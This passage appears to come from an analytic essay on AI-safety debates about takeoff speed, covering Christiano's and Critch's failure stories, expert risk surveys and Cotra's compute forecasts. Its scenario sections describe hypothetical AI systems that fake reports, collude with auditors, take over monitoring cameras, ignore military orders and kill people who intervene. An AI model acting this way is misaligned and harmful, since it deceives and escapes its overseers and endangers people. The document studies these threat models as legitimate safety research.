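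In this scenario, society eventually relies on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if a large number failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes a few of them fail, and the disruption puts others in situations they weren't trained for, so they fail too. Afterwards people can't get rid of the systems that remain. People could also lose control without visible destruction, if military leaders gave an order one day and the machines ignored it.

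This collapse is rapid even though AI has been improving gradually for years, so a gradual takeoff can still end in a catastrophe that most people don't see coming. The story brings back the treacherous turn without a jump in ability, because the sudden change is in whether AI systems would gain from betrayal.

One commenter doubted that the most influential AI systems would want a catastrophe, since they would have the most to lose, and suggested they might police one another instead. The commenter offered an analogy: world leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Another commenter replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords at about the same time in the early twentieth century, without much coordination. The first commenter still expected influence-seeking systems to eventually become able to cause a catastrophe together, but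 was quite uncertain.

Christiano still thought takeoff speed mattered. Both stories assume that people use AI widely before disaster strikes, which becomes less likely the faster progress is. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the older picture of one AI taking its makers by surprise, with the same basic problems arising inside a laboratory instead of across the world. He called fast takeoff a key risk factor, but was "scared even if we have several years".

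### What readers added and corrected

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these debates, thought the two stories left out too much. He suggested that AI-powered propaganda might drive everybody effectively insane, or that groups of people might use AI to build "utopias" that were terrible. AI systems might also fix human values in place before people had worked out what those values should be. In another scenario, AI-run companies merge easily because AIs can combine their goals, until a single AI controls a country's whole economy and turns on humanity. He still found the traditional sudden takeover plausible if there was a large hardware overhang. He worried that readers would remember one vivid story and forget the other risks.

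Christiano replied that company mergers and sudden takeover would worsen the problems he described, and that the other scenarios were mostly separate problems. He had deliberately described a world close to business as usual because he wanted to know whether people rejected the idea of any risk at all, or only aggravating factors such as war and fast takeoff.

A Vox article by the journalist Dylan Matthews presented Christiano's stories as being about human irrelevance and persuasive machines. A commenter objected that AI systems in conflict with humanity would end up controlling armies, and could use them to seize resources and kill people. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and that his word "influence" had probably encouraged it. He regarded control of the military as a central example of influence. But he didn't think a robot army was essential. He thought disaster would probably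 come before AI could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to take over than winning a war.

Christiano also admitted that the story about measurable goals was misleading about time. He had focused on the last period in which people could still change course, but that period might seem brief to an outside observer. He expected a robot takeover to follow soon after things went wrong, perhaps within about a year, so readers who took "slow-rolling catastrophe" to mean decades of decline had misunderstood him. However, he thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

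### Two stories from 2021

On 31 March 2021, Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any one person or AI being responsible. In the first, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that advises managers and then replaces them, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, and within a few years hardly any people work in them. They produce so many cheap goods that regulators can't easily show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

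Critch then changed the details, so that in one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks keep up by automating themselves. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI might therefore achieve little unless people also reduced the competitive pressure.

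Critch also told a fast version. A company releases bargaining software on the first day, and by day 150 automated organisations have deals with almost every major company. In the second year, they build factories that each build five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days (6¹⁰). He believed the underlying process could arise in either a slow or a fast takeoff, and asked readers not to focus too much on speed.

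Some readers doubted that competition alone was enough to cause failure. One pointed out that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as completely and compete just as well, and asked when such a company would start to act against their interests.

A week later, Christiano published a longer version of his story about measurable goals, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021). In the story, AI designs factories, weapons and investments that people no longer understand, so they judge the AI by its results. In the early stages, a financial adviser puts clients' money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report income it never earned. In a war game, military drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can make the reports from the city look good.

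People fix each of these problems with better audits, more cameras and penalties for fraud discovered later. The fixes work for years, but machines that people don't understand do more and more of the monitoring. Finally, AI systems take over the cameras and data centres and feed them good news forever. They kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave another reason why people might lose track of what is happening. At present, whoever sets an AI to work often has to understand the job well, but AI could take over that task too.

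In Christiano's 2021 story, which he did not present as a forecast, alignment is harder, society copes better, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If the difficulty of alignment and the competence of society were unrelated, about 1–4% of futures would be at least this extreme on both. He guessed that going from a "kind of weird" world to runaway progress would take between 3 and 30 years, and set the story near the 3-year end. He thought a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

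### Sorting the scenarios

In September 2021, Clarke and Sammy Martin sorted seven well-known scenarios by whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and where the bad goals come from. These goals may arise because developers reward the wrong thing (outer misalignment) or because an AI learns a different goal from the one they reward (inner misalignment).

| Scenario | AI progress | Who takes over | Source of the bad goals |
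|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence, outer version | Jump | One AI | Wrong reward |
| Sudden superintelligence, inner version | Jump | One AI | Different goal learned |
| Critch's fast economy | Jump over several months | Many AIs | Wrong reward |
| Christiano's measurable goals | Gradual | Many AIs | Wrong reward |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Gradual | Many AIs | Wrong reward |
| Critch's Production Web | Gradual | Many AIs | Wrong reward |
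| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Gradual | Many AIs | Different goal learned |
| Kokotajlo's short lead | Gradual | One AI | Either |

Clarke and Martin then examined what each scenario assumes. In a sudden takeover, an AI has to be capable enough to defeat everybody from a very weak starting position. When progress is gradual, the AI needs less ability because people have already handed over factories, money and weapons. But the slow scenarios assume that people will keep using dangerous systems for years, even if accidents have warned them, so they depend on society responding badly rather than on AI improving quickly.

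These scenarios also depend on how well quick fixes work. The dangerous case is when patches work well enough to make people confident and then fail once the systems are powerful. If people can always patch a faulty system, there is no catastrophe, and if patches never work, accidents keep happening and people may stop in time. Clarke and Martin thought existing training methods were heading towards the dangerous case, at least for wrongly chosen rewards.

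### Whether the stories made gradual takeoff look dangerous

Ngo was sceptical of the story about measurable goals, and thought such an extraordinary claim needed more support than half a blog post by Christiano and a follow-up by Clarke. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people usually try to stop clearly disastrous uses. He also argued that large technology companies have enough cash that they don't need to take desperate risks, and that governments can punish them. Finally, he thought an AI clever enough to suppress surveys and outwit regulators should be able to learn goals that are hard to measure, just as people learn from vague instructions.

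Christiano answered that the AI systems in his story understand what they are doing. Their developers work by trial and error, because they don't understand the systems and can only choose among them by their results. He thought it an open question whether AI trained on short tasks would go on to pursue what people measure or what they really want. Ngo stopped fully endorsing his criticism after learning he had misread the story as being about narrow AI. His points about governments and companies don't depend on that misreading. They concern the assumption that the slow scenarios rely on most, according to Clarke and Martin.

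Countries have shown restraint with some dangerous technologies but not others. After 1945, they built nuclear weapons but didn't use them in every war where they might have helped. But they kept burning fossil fuels long after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. AI would be more like fossil fuels if the profits came early and the damage came late and fell on everyone. AI follows this pattern in Christiano's and Critch's stories because they chose to write them that way.

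There was little direct evidence about how AI itself would behave. One reader of *What failure looks like* mentioned an AI trained to play a boat-racing game that collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. This supports the claim that AI will exploit a badly chosen measure. But the AI did so openly, and the reader asked why it hadn't raced properly to fool its developers, as an influence-seeking system would. The AI was probably far too simple to plan such a deception, so the example is weak evidence either way about more capable systems.

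One coherent scenario was enough to refute the claim that a catastrophe needs a sudden jump. The scenarios published in these years met that standard, but they didn't show that such a catastrophe was likely. Christiano himself wrote that any precise vision of disaster would be highly improbable. Many improbable scenarios can still add up to a serious risk. If there were twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. But these scenarios are far from independent, because most of them won't happen if alignment is easy or if people respond well to accidents. Estimating the overall risk would take a different kind of work, such as Joe Carlsmith's premise-by-premise argument for the funder Open Philanthropy, or surveys of how likely researchers thought each scenario was.

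The stories probably did more to make gradual takeoff a working assumption than to change anyone's estimate of the danger. Someone persuaded by Christiano's case against a jump no longer had to wonder whether AI safety still mattered. Ngo's warning about fields that change their reasons applies here, since people who had already chosen this career had an obvious motive to find such stories convincing. Some people may not have needed the stories. A commenter on Adamczewski's post believed that many who worried about a sudden jump had always considered it unlikely, but serious enough to prepare for.

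### "Gradual Disempowerment"

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea of a slow loss of control in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, institutions have less reason to look after the people it replaces.

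Losses of human influence can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments that depend less on their citizens have less reason to restrain those companies. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose their influence in this way even if AI improved only gradually and no AI systems coordinated to seize power.

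This account fills part of the gap Clarke had found in Christiano's story about measurable goals by explaining why people might lose the power to reverse a change they had come to regret. It also resembles Critch's argument about competition. Like the earlier stories, it describes a possible mechanism without measuring its strength. It also leaves open whether people would use their remaining political power to protect their position before they lost it.

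## What surveys and observers recorded, 2019–2021

In late 2019, a user called EarlyVelcro complained on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was steering everyone towards AI safety. EarlyVelcro also claimed that most researchers seemed "to be moving away from a fast takeoff view" and towards a softer one, in which the effects of AI are widely spread. The user found it odd that leading effective altruist organisations had become more confident about AI safety over the same period, because a soft takeoff made it harder to see how much of the work would help.

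EarlyVelcro gave no source for the claim about researchers. Even if every researcher had moved away from fast takeoff, they could all still have thought it more likely than not, for example if their confidence in it had fallen from 70% to 55%. People also still disagreed about what "slow" meant.

### Who spoke in public

One person who replied to EarlyVelcro doubted the claim. The commenter said that researchers seemed to differ widely about both takeoff speed and how soon powerful AI would arrive, so a few articles on one side couldn't show how opinion was distributed. The commenter also suspected that people who expected a sudden jump to powerful AI soon were less likely to say so in public.

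When asked why, the commenter listed many possible reasons. Such people might not want to seem like extremists, frighten anyone, or put off donors and established AI researchers. They might worry about encouraging governments to race or drawing attention to techniques they thought would lead to powerful AI. They might also fear accusations of scaremongering for money. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had published an anonymous colleague's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, and later apologised. The commenter called the list "mere intuitions and wild speculations", and had spoken one-on-one with few established safety researchers.

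Another commenter was sceptical and thought that people exaggerate risks more often than they hide them, because many people in AI safety came from a community where it was rather "cool" to say frightening or unpopular things.

There is a little evidence that some people did hold back. In 2021, a participant in a survey of researchers from the previous August remembered feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities, in case they made the field look weird. This person gave them anyway, but had twice noticed giving unusually low chances of transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. That is one person's experience, and it concerns when AI will arrive rather than how suddenly. But MIRI's researchers had published little in reply to Christiano, for lack of time, so the forums could have made support for gradual takeoff look stronger than it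 was even if nobody was afraid to speak.

Barnett had a similar impression to EarlyVelcro's. In a discussion at about the same time, he wrote that more people appeared to accept continuous takeoff, and that he thought this had made researchers more optimistic. He said many researchers he had talked to were suspicious of the idea that one project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world, though some still considered a fast takeoff likely.

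Someone objected that the arguments under discussion change in any active field. Writing about a new problem doesn't mean a researcher has rejected the old ones. Barnett replied that if the old arguments had been sound, he would have expected people to refine them, but some of the new ones seemed very different, such as Christiano's story about measurable goals. The objection is a good reason not to infer what researchers believe from what they publish. It applies less to what they told Barnett in conversation, although he didn't say how many people he had talked to or how he knew them.

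### Which premise people had given up

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people in AI safety were no longer pushing Bostrom's arguments. He also said he had "no conception" of how widely supported each argument was. In his view, the newer picture of slightly misaligned AI systems gradually gaining power had little in common with the older one of a sudden explosion in a single system.

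Sammy Martin argued in 2020 that the change was smaller than this. He thought people had become less confident that progress would be discontinuous but had kept most of the other premises. Both sides still expected AI to improve extremely quickly once it could do everything a human can. Martin quoted Christiano, who had said in an interview that safety researchers roughly agreed on this and mainly disagreed about what would happen before then.

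According to Martin, the old argument about recursive self-improvement shows that progress will be very rapid once AI is better than people at everything. Progress today is much slower, so it must speed up before then. But the argument doesn't establish whether it speeds up gradually or all at once. To conclude that there will be a sudden jump, one has to add the claim that there is a threshold below which a self-improving AI makes a few improvements and stops, and above which it keeps improving.

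Martin illustrated the difference by adding a curve to a diagram from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's line bends sharply when AI reaches human level, and again at the crossover, where AI takes over most of the work of improving itself. Martin's curve steepens steadily before human level because weaker AI already speeds up research a little. It ends up about as steep as Bostrom's, but it reaches human level sooner.

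On this account, someone could move from Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's by giving up only the belief in a threshold. They could still believe that a superhuman AI would rapidly improve itself in a world without other advanced AI, but they would expect the world to be full of other advanced AI by the time a superhuman one appeared.

To illustrate the remaining disagreement, Martin used a list by the AI researcher Stuart Russell of abilities that AI still lacked. Martin considered an AI that understands language, builds on what it has learned and discovers new kinds of action, but is bad at managing its own thinking. He took Christiano's view to be that this AI would be fairly capable compared with one that had all four abilities. MIRI's researchers, as he understood them, would expect it to be much less capable. He found Christiano's position more intuitive but didn't know how much weight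 to give the intuition.

Shah agreed that the dispute was mainly about the path to powerful AI, but thought the path mattered a great deal. Another reader doubted that continuity was a real feature of the world, arguing that everything is continuous when seen closely enough, while on an evolutionary timescale the step from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant. Martin answered that "discontinuous" roughly described whether existing trends continue, and that it was more useful for predicting the future than for describing the past.

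Martin drew on posts, comments and interviews from a small number of people. He explained what a researcher had to stop believing to accept gradual takeoff, but didn't establish how many had done so. He wrote that many people still expected a discontinuity, though finding out how many would have required a survey.

### The scenario survey of August 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke and two colleagues sent an online questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. The recipients worked independently or at organisations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a shortened version of the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

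They asked researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% of the probability among six options:

- "Superintelligence", in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world
- Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems
- Christiano's story about measurable goals
- a war between humans that AI had made worse
- deliberate misuse of AI
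- any other scenario

The median probability respondents gave was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Some respondents explained in comments what they meant by "other", but Clarke and colleagues found that most of these scenarios had never been described publicly.

The scenarios had similar medians, but individual respondents spread their probabilities unevenly. Almost all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points.

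To judge how large that disagreement is, imagine the respondents split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. The mean for every scenario would be about 17%. One person in six would be 83 points above it and the other five would be 17 points below, so the average distance would be:

(1/6 × 83) + (5/6 × 17) ≈ 28 points

The actual disagreement about "Superintelligence" was almost half as large as this extreme case.

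Individual researchers weren't confident either. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds on a fair die), even though respondents had been asked not to give a probability for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

In the result most relevant to takeoff, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. That is about 52 people if all 75 respondents answered this question. The share among all 135 researchers surveyed would then be between 39%, if none of the 60 who didn't respond had lowered theirs, and 83%, if all of them had. So if respondents remembered their earlier views correctly, at least a large minority of those surveyed had become less worried about this scenario relative to others.

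But Clarke and colleagues warned that these people didn't necessarily find fast takeoff any less plausible than before. They might just have come to think some other catastrophe was more likely to happen first. For example, suppose a researcher once saw a 5% risk of catastrophe from a sudden superintelligence and a 2.5% risk from everything else, so that superintelligence made up two-thirds of the total. If the researcher later noticed another 7.5% risk from war and misuse, superintelligence's share would fall to one-third, even though its risk was still 5%.

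This explanation is plausible because most of the alternatives were new. Clarke and his colleagues thought that nearly all had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who joined the field in 2014 would have had few to choose from. The scenario also combined several claims: a single AI, hostile goals, a rapid rise and complete domination. Someone might have lowered their probability for it because they expected several AI projects to stay close together, or because they thought alignment would be easier. The 69% figure is consistent with a decline in belief in fast takeoff, but also with people having only learned about more dangers.

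The other results don't show how likely respondents thought a fast takeoff was either. On average, they put roughly a third of the probability of a misaligned AI takeover on "Superintelligence" and the rest on Christiano's two stories. But they were assuming that a catastrophe had happened, and many of them probably considered a sudden takeoff more dangerous than a gradual one, so they may have thought it less than half as likely.

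Suppose a researcher gives a sudden takeoff a 20% chance and a gradual one an 80% chance, and thinks catastrophe would follow 40% of sudden takeoffs and 10% of gradual ones. Each scenario adds 8 percentage points of risk (0.2 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.1), so half the danger comes from sudden takeoff even though a gradual one is four times as likely. Such a researcher could put a lot of weight on "Superintelligence" in this survey and still plan for a gradual takeoff.

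The full results went to people who asked for them, and Scott Alexander described some in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median respondent saw about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, but answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, and technical people slightly more about failures to control AI. Alexander concluded that some people were still concerned about a sudden superintelligence but that concerns had "diversified a lot over the past few years". Researchers had not abandoned the older scenario, and still gave it about as much probability as any of the four named alternatives.

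### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent out a survey asking how large the risk from AI was. It went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38%.

He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The first was that humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and the second was that AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers ranged from around 1% to 98% or more.

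Neither question mentions takeoff. Before publishing the results, Bensinger posted the questions in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* and invited readers to guess the answers. One reader correctly predicted that MIRI's researchers would give much higher estimates than other people, though only five respondents named MIRI as their employer. This gap could arise if MIRI's researchers expected a sudden takeoff and others didn't. Shah, for instance, had put the chance of doom at about 10% overall but 70% if there was a sudden jump. But MIRI's researchers also had other reasons for thinking alignment hard, and Bensinger didn't ask respondents the reasons for their estimates.

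In 2017, Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems. In the survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) put the chance above 10%. He thought the lower figure partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but admitted that his original guess might have been wrong. There was no earlier survey with the same question to compare the result with.

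There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. Several respondents disagreed about what the questions meant, and some said they might answer differently after more thought. Shah warned readers not to quote the survey as showing that experts predicted a 30% chance of doom. One commenter compared the survey answers with about fifteen public estimates and found that the answers would have ranked roughly fourth highest. Another suggested that people gave lower numbers in public to avoid seeming strange. If so, the silence that EarlyVelcro's critic suspected applied at least to estimates of risk. However, different questions and a self-selected group of respondents could also have produced the difference.

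### What machine learning researchers expected

Machine learning researchers, most of whom didn't work on safety, had answered more direct questions about speed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level machine intelligence.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people between June and August 2022 who had published at two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial. The survey repeated most of the questions from a 2016 survey that AI Impacts researchers had helped to run. In one question, respondents judged an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological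 progress, including progress in AI. This feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The 2016 figures differ by at most one percentage point from those in the original paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Overall, opinion hardly changed. The average probability, calculated from the middle of each range (10%, 30% and so on), was about 43% in 2016 and 45% in 2022. More people called the argument "likely" in 2022, but fewer called it "quite likely".

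This stability is compatible with a shift towards gradual takeoff among safety researchers. Christiano could have agreed with every step of the argument, since he expected AI to speed up AI research and growth to become extremely fast within a few years. The question concerns how strong the feedback loop is once AI does nearly all the research, not whether weaker AI will have transformed the world before then.

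AI Impacts also asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

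These answers suggest that machine learning researchers expected a slower rise beyond human level than either side of the safety debate did. They put most of their probability on what Bostrom calls a slow takeoff, which takes decades or longer. According to Martin, Christiano and MIRI both expected this rise to be very quick.

Christiano's view, though, is about the years before machines can do every job more cheaply than people. By the time they can, they would probably have been doing many jobs for some time, and a gradual takeoff in his sense could be nearly over. AI Impacts didn't ask the machine learning researchers it surveyed how much the world would have changed by then, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of his view.

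### A questionnaire about takeoff itself

Neither Clarke and his colleagues nor Bensinger asked safety researchers directly how fast they expected takeoff to be. At least one questionnaire from the period did include the question, although its intended respondents were a broader group. Kilian, a researcher developing scenarios for advanced AI, asked people to rate how likely each of four kinds of takeoff was:

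- slow, over decades or longer
- moderate and uncontrolled, over months or years
- moderate and controlled, over months or years
- fast, over hours to weeks

The form seems to be connected with *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which used data collected from experts in the public and private sectors. The study reported greater uncertainty about scenarios with one powerful AI agent, confidence in scenarios with many agents, and increased concern about alignment failures and influence-seeking. Those findings fit the move away from expecting a single dominant AI, but a world with many AI systems could still arrive suddenly, as in Critch's fast economy.

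The takeoff question would have been a poor test of Christiano's view in any case. A takeoff he called slow might last only a few years, so it would count as "moderate" on this form, as would some of the abrupt takeoffs he argued against. Respondents also had to assume that AI would be able to improve itself recursively, and the form's stated purpose was to explore scenarios rather than to forecast.

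Surveyors could have gotten clearer answers by describing Christiano's doubling test and asking safety researchers how likely it was to be met. They could also have asked what the researchers assumed when planning their work, since someone might give fast takeoff a 40% chance and still prepare only for a gradual one. Asking the same people again a few years later would have shown who had changed their mind.

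*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still found significant gaps in the existing surveys. A February 2026 survey, answered by 59 people at a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety, covered the size of the risk, the arrival of human-level AI and how to divide resources, but not the speed of takeoff.

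## Continuity in Open Philanthropy's reports, 2020–2023

Surveyors had rarely asked safety researchers how fast they expected takeoff to be. Meanwhile, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably supplied most of the money for AI safety, were trying to calculate when powerful AI would arrive and how much it would speed up the world economy. Most of them assumed smooth trends and used them to calculate something else, such as an arrival date, though a reader could easily mistake their reports for evidence of gradual takeoff.

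### What the reports were for

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, argued that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The foundation chose its priorities partly on the basis of such claims, which are hard to check, so its staff began "worldview investigations". They wrote down their most debatable views and invited criticism of them. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, they wrote that changing either their own minds or their critics' would be a major benefit.

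*Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists the first results. Joe Carlsmith estimated the computing power of the human brain, Ajeya Cotra drafted a forecast of transformative AI, David Roodman modelled economic growth, and Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from the history of other research projects. A later reading list, *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, states that the foundation has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree.

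Open Philanthropy's researchers worked with people who took part in the forum debates. Christiano was one of the foundation's technical advisers, and Cotra's report grew out of discussions with him and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Cotra wrote that her conclusions were her own, but her report isn't independent confirmation of Christiano's views.

### Cotra's biological anchors

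Cotra forecast when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20–30% a year. That is about the growth rate in Christiano's four-year doubling, so she was forecasting roughly when such a doubling could begin if people put the AI to work immediately.

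For each future year, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared the computing power needed for training with the amount a developer could buy. She calculated the first quantity, measured in single arithmetic operations, as:

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs per second of its experience. She assumed the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ a second and multiplied by ten, because she judged the AI designs of 2020 somewhat less efficient than brains. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples such a network needs, which she estimated from scaling laws. H, the "effective horizon", is the number of seconds of experience the AI needs before it gets useful feedback on what it did.

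The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. An AI learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a research project might wait years for it. Depending on the horizon, her median estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

Cotra gave this brain-based calculation 65% of the probability, split between short horizons (20%), medium ones (30%) and long ones (15%). She gave 10% to the idea that a transformative AI needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gave another 10% to training that uses as much computation as all animal brains performed during evolution, and 5% to training that uses as much as one person's brain performs while they grow up. The last 10% covered the chance that none of these would be enough.

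She then projected that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also projected that the largest budget for a single training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until 2040, then rise towards a limit of 1% of the largest country's output. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objected that $1 billion was too high for 2025 and that a budget based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo programme was closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

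A simplified version shows how these trends produce a date. It starts from about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020 and assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate as prices and that the budget grows by 3% a year after 2040. The last column is the product of the three before it and gives the training run's size as the number of operations 2020 algorithms would have needed.

| Year | Largest budget | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective operations |
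|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 16-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 256-fold | 1.2 × 10³³ |
| 2050 | $240 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 4,100-fold | 4.1 × 10³⁵ |
| 2052 | $260 billion | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 7,100-fold | 1.3 × 10³⁶ |

If training takes 10³⁶ operations, the figure Davidson later used as his median, somebody can afford it in about 2052. Cotra's full calculation used a range of requirements and also gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with 2% on her conservative assumptions and 45% on her aggressive ones.

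Cotra modeled all three trends as smooth. She also treated the requirement as a threshold that a developer either reaches or doesn't. Her calculation doesn't estimate what AI can do just below that threshold, and it doesn't include AI speeding up research before reaching it. The resulting date is therefore compatible with either slow or fast takeoff.

Cotra did give one reason to expect a gradual transition. She thought that AI trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the work people are paid to do, such as customer service and routine programming. Suppose this AI needs 10³¹ operations and a transformative one needs 10³⁸. On the assumptions in the table, the first would be affordable in about 2035 and the second in about 2060, leaving 25 years of useful AI before transformative AI. If training on short tasks turns out to be enough for every task, the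 two could arrive almost together. The underlying trends are the same and smooth in both cases, so the length of the gap depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the first.

### The dispute over the method

In late 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach. Scott Alexander explained the dispute to a wider audience in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. By his account, Yudkowsky thought that people keep making forecasts from biology and that these never work. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the world ends, someone will publish another such forecast putting AGI 30 years away.

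In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in 2010, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Defenders of Cotra's report answered the charge that such forecasts always slip by arguing that her method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had used it years earlier. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the date is right.

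Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that engineers don't build things the way evolution does, so knowing how much computation a brain uses doesn't help much in estimating how much an AI needs. Christiano had compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions were typically 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient. If the gap is similar across many fields, the brain is a rough guide to how much computation an AI needs. One defender of the method, a former CHAI researcher, admitted years later that the support for this was "very small and fragile", but still thought every other way of forecasting AI was worse.

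Cotra and Yudkowsky's disagreement about new ideas bears most directly on takeoff. Cotra treated ordinary improvements in algorithms as steadily lowering the cost of training. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find entirely new approaches, which would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the day, yet aeroplanes were common by 1920. If AI progress depends on ideas of this kind, AI capabilities could jump even while computing power grows smoothly.

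In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report but still found it useful. He read it as a rough limit on how long AI could take if people had to rely on brute force, and accepted that a breakthrough could bring it sooner. On this reading, the report's smooth trends don't rule out a jump, which makes it easier to defend but also means that nobody can cite it as evidence for continuity.

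### Two models of economic growth

Roodman asked whether history gave any reason to expect very fast growth. He fitted a curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to the present. Without its random shocks and smaller terms, his model is:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+B)

Dividing by output Y gives a growth rate of a × Y^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If B is positive, the rate rises as the economy gets larger, because a richer world can spend more on the technology that makes it richer. Roodman's fit had a positive B, and the curve reached infinity around 2047. Output can't be infinite, so growth would have to hit some limit first, but the model shows that explosive growth wouldn't break with the very long-run trend.

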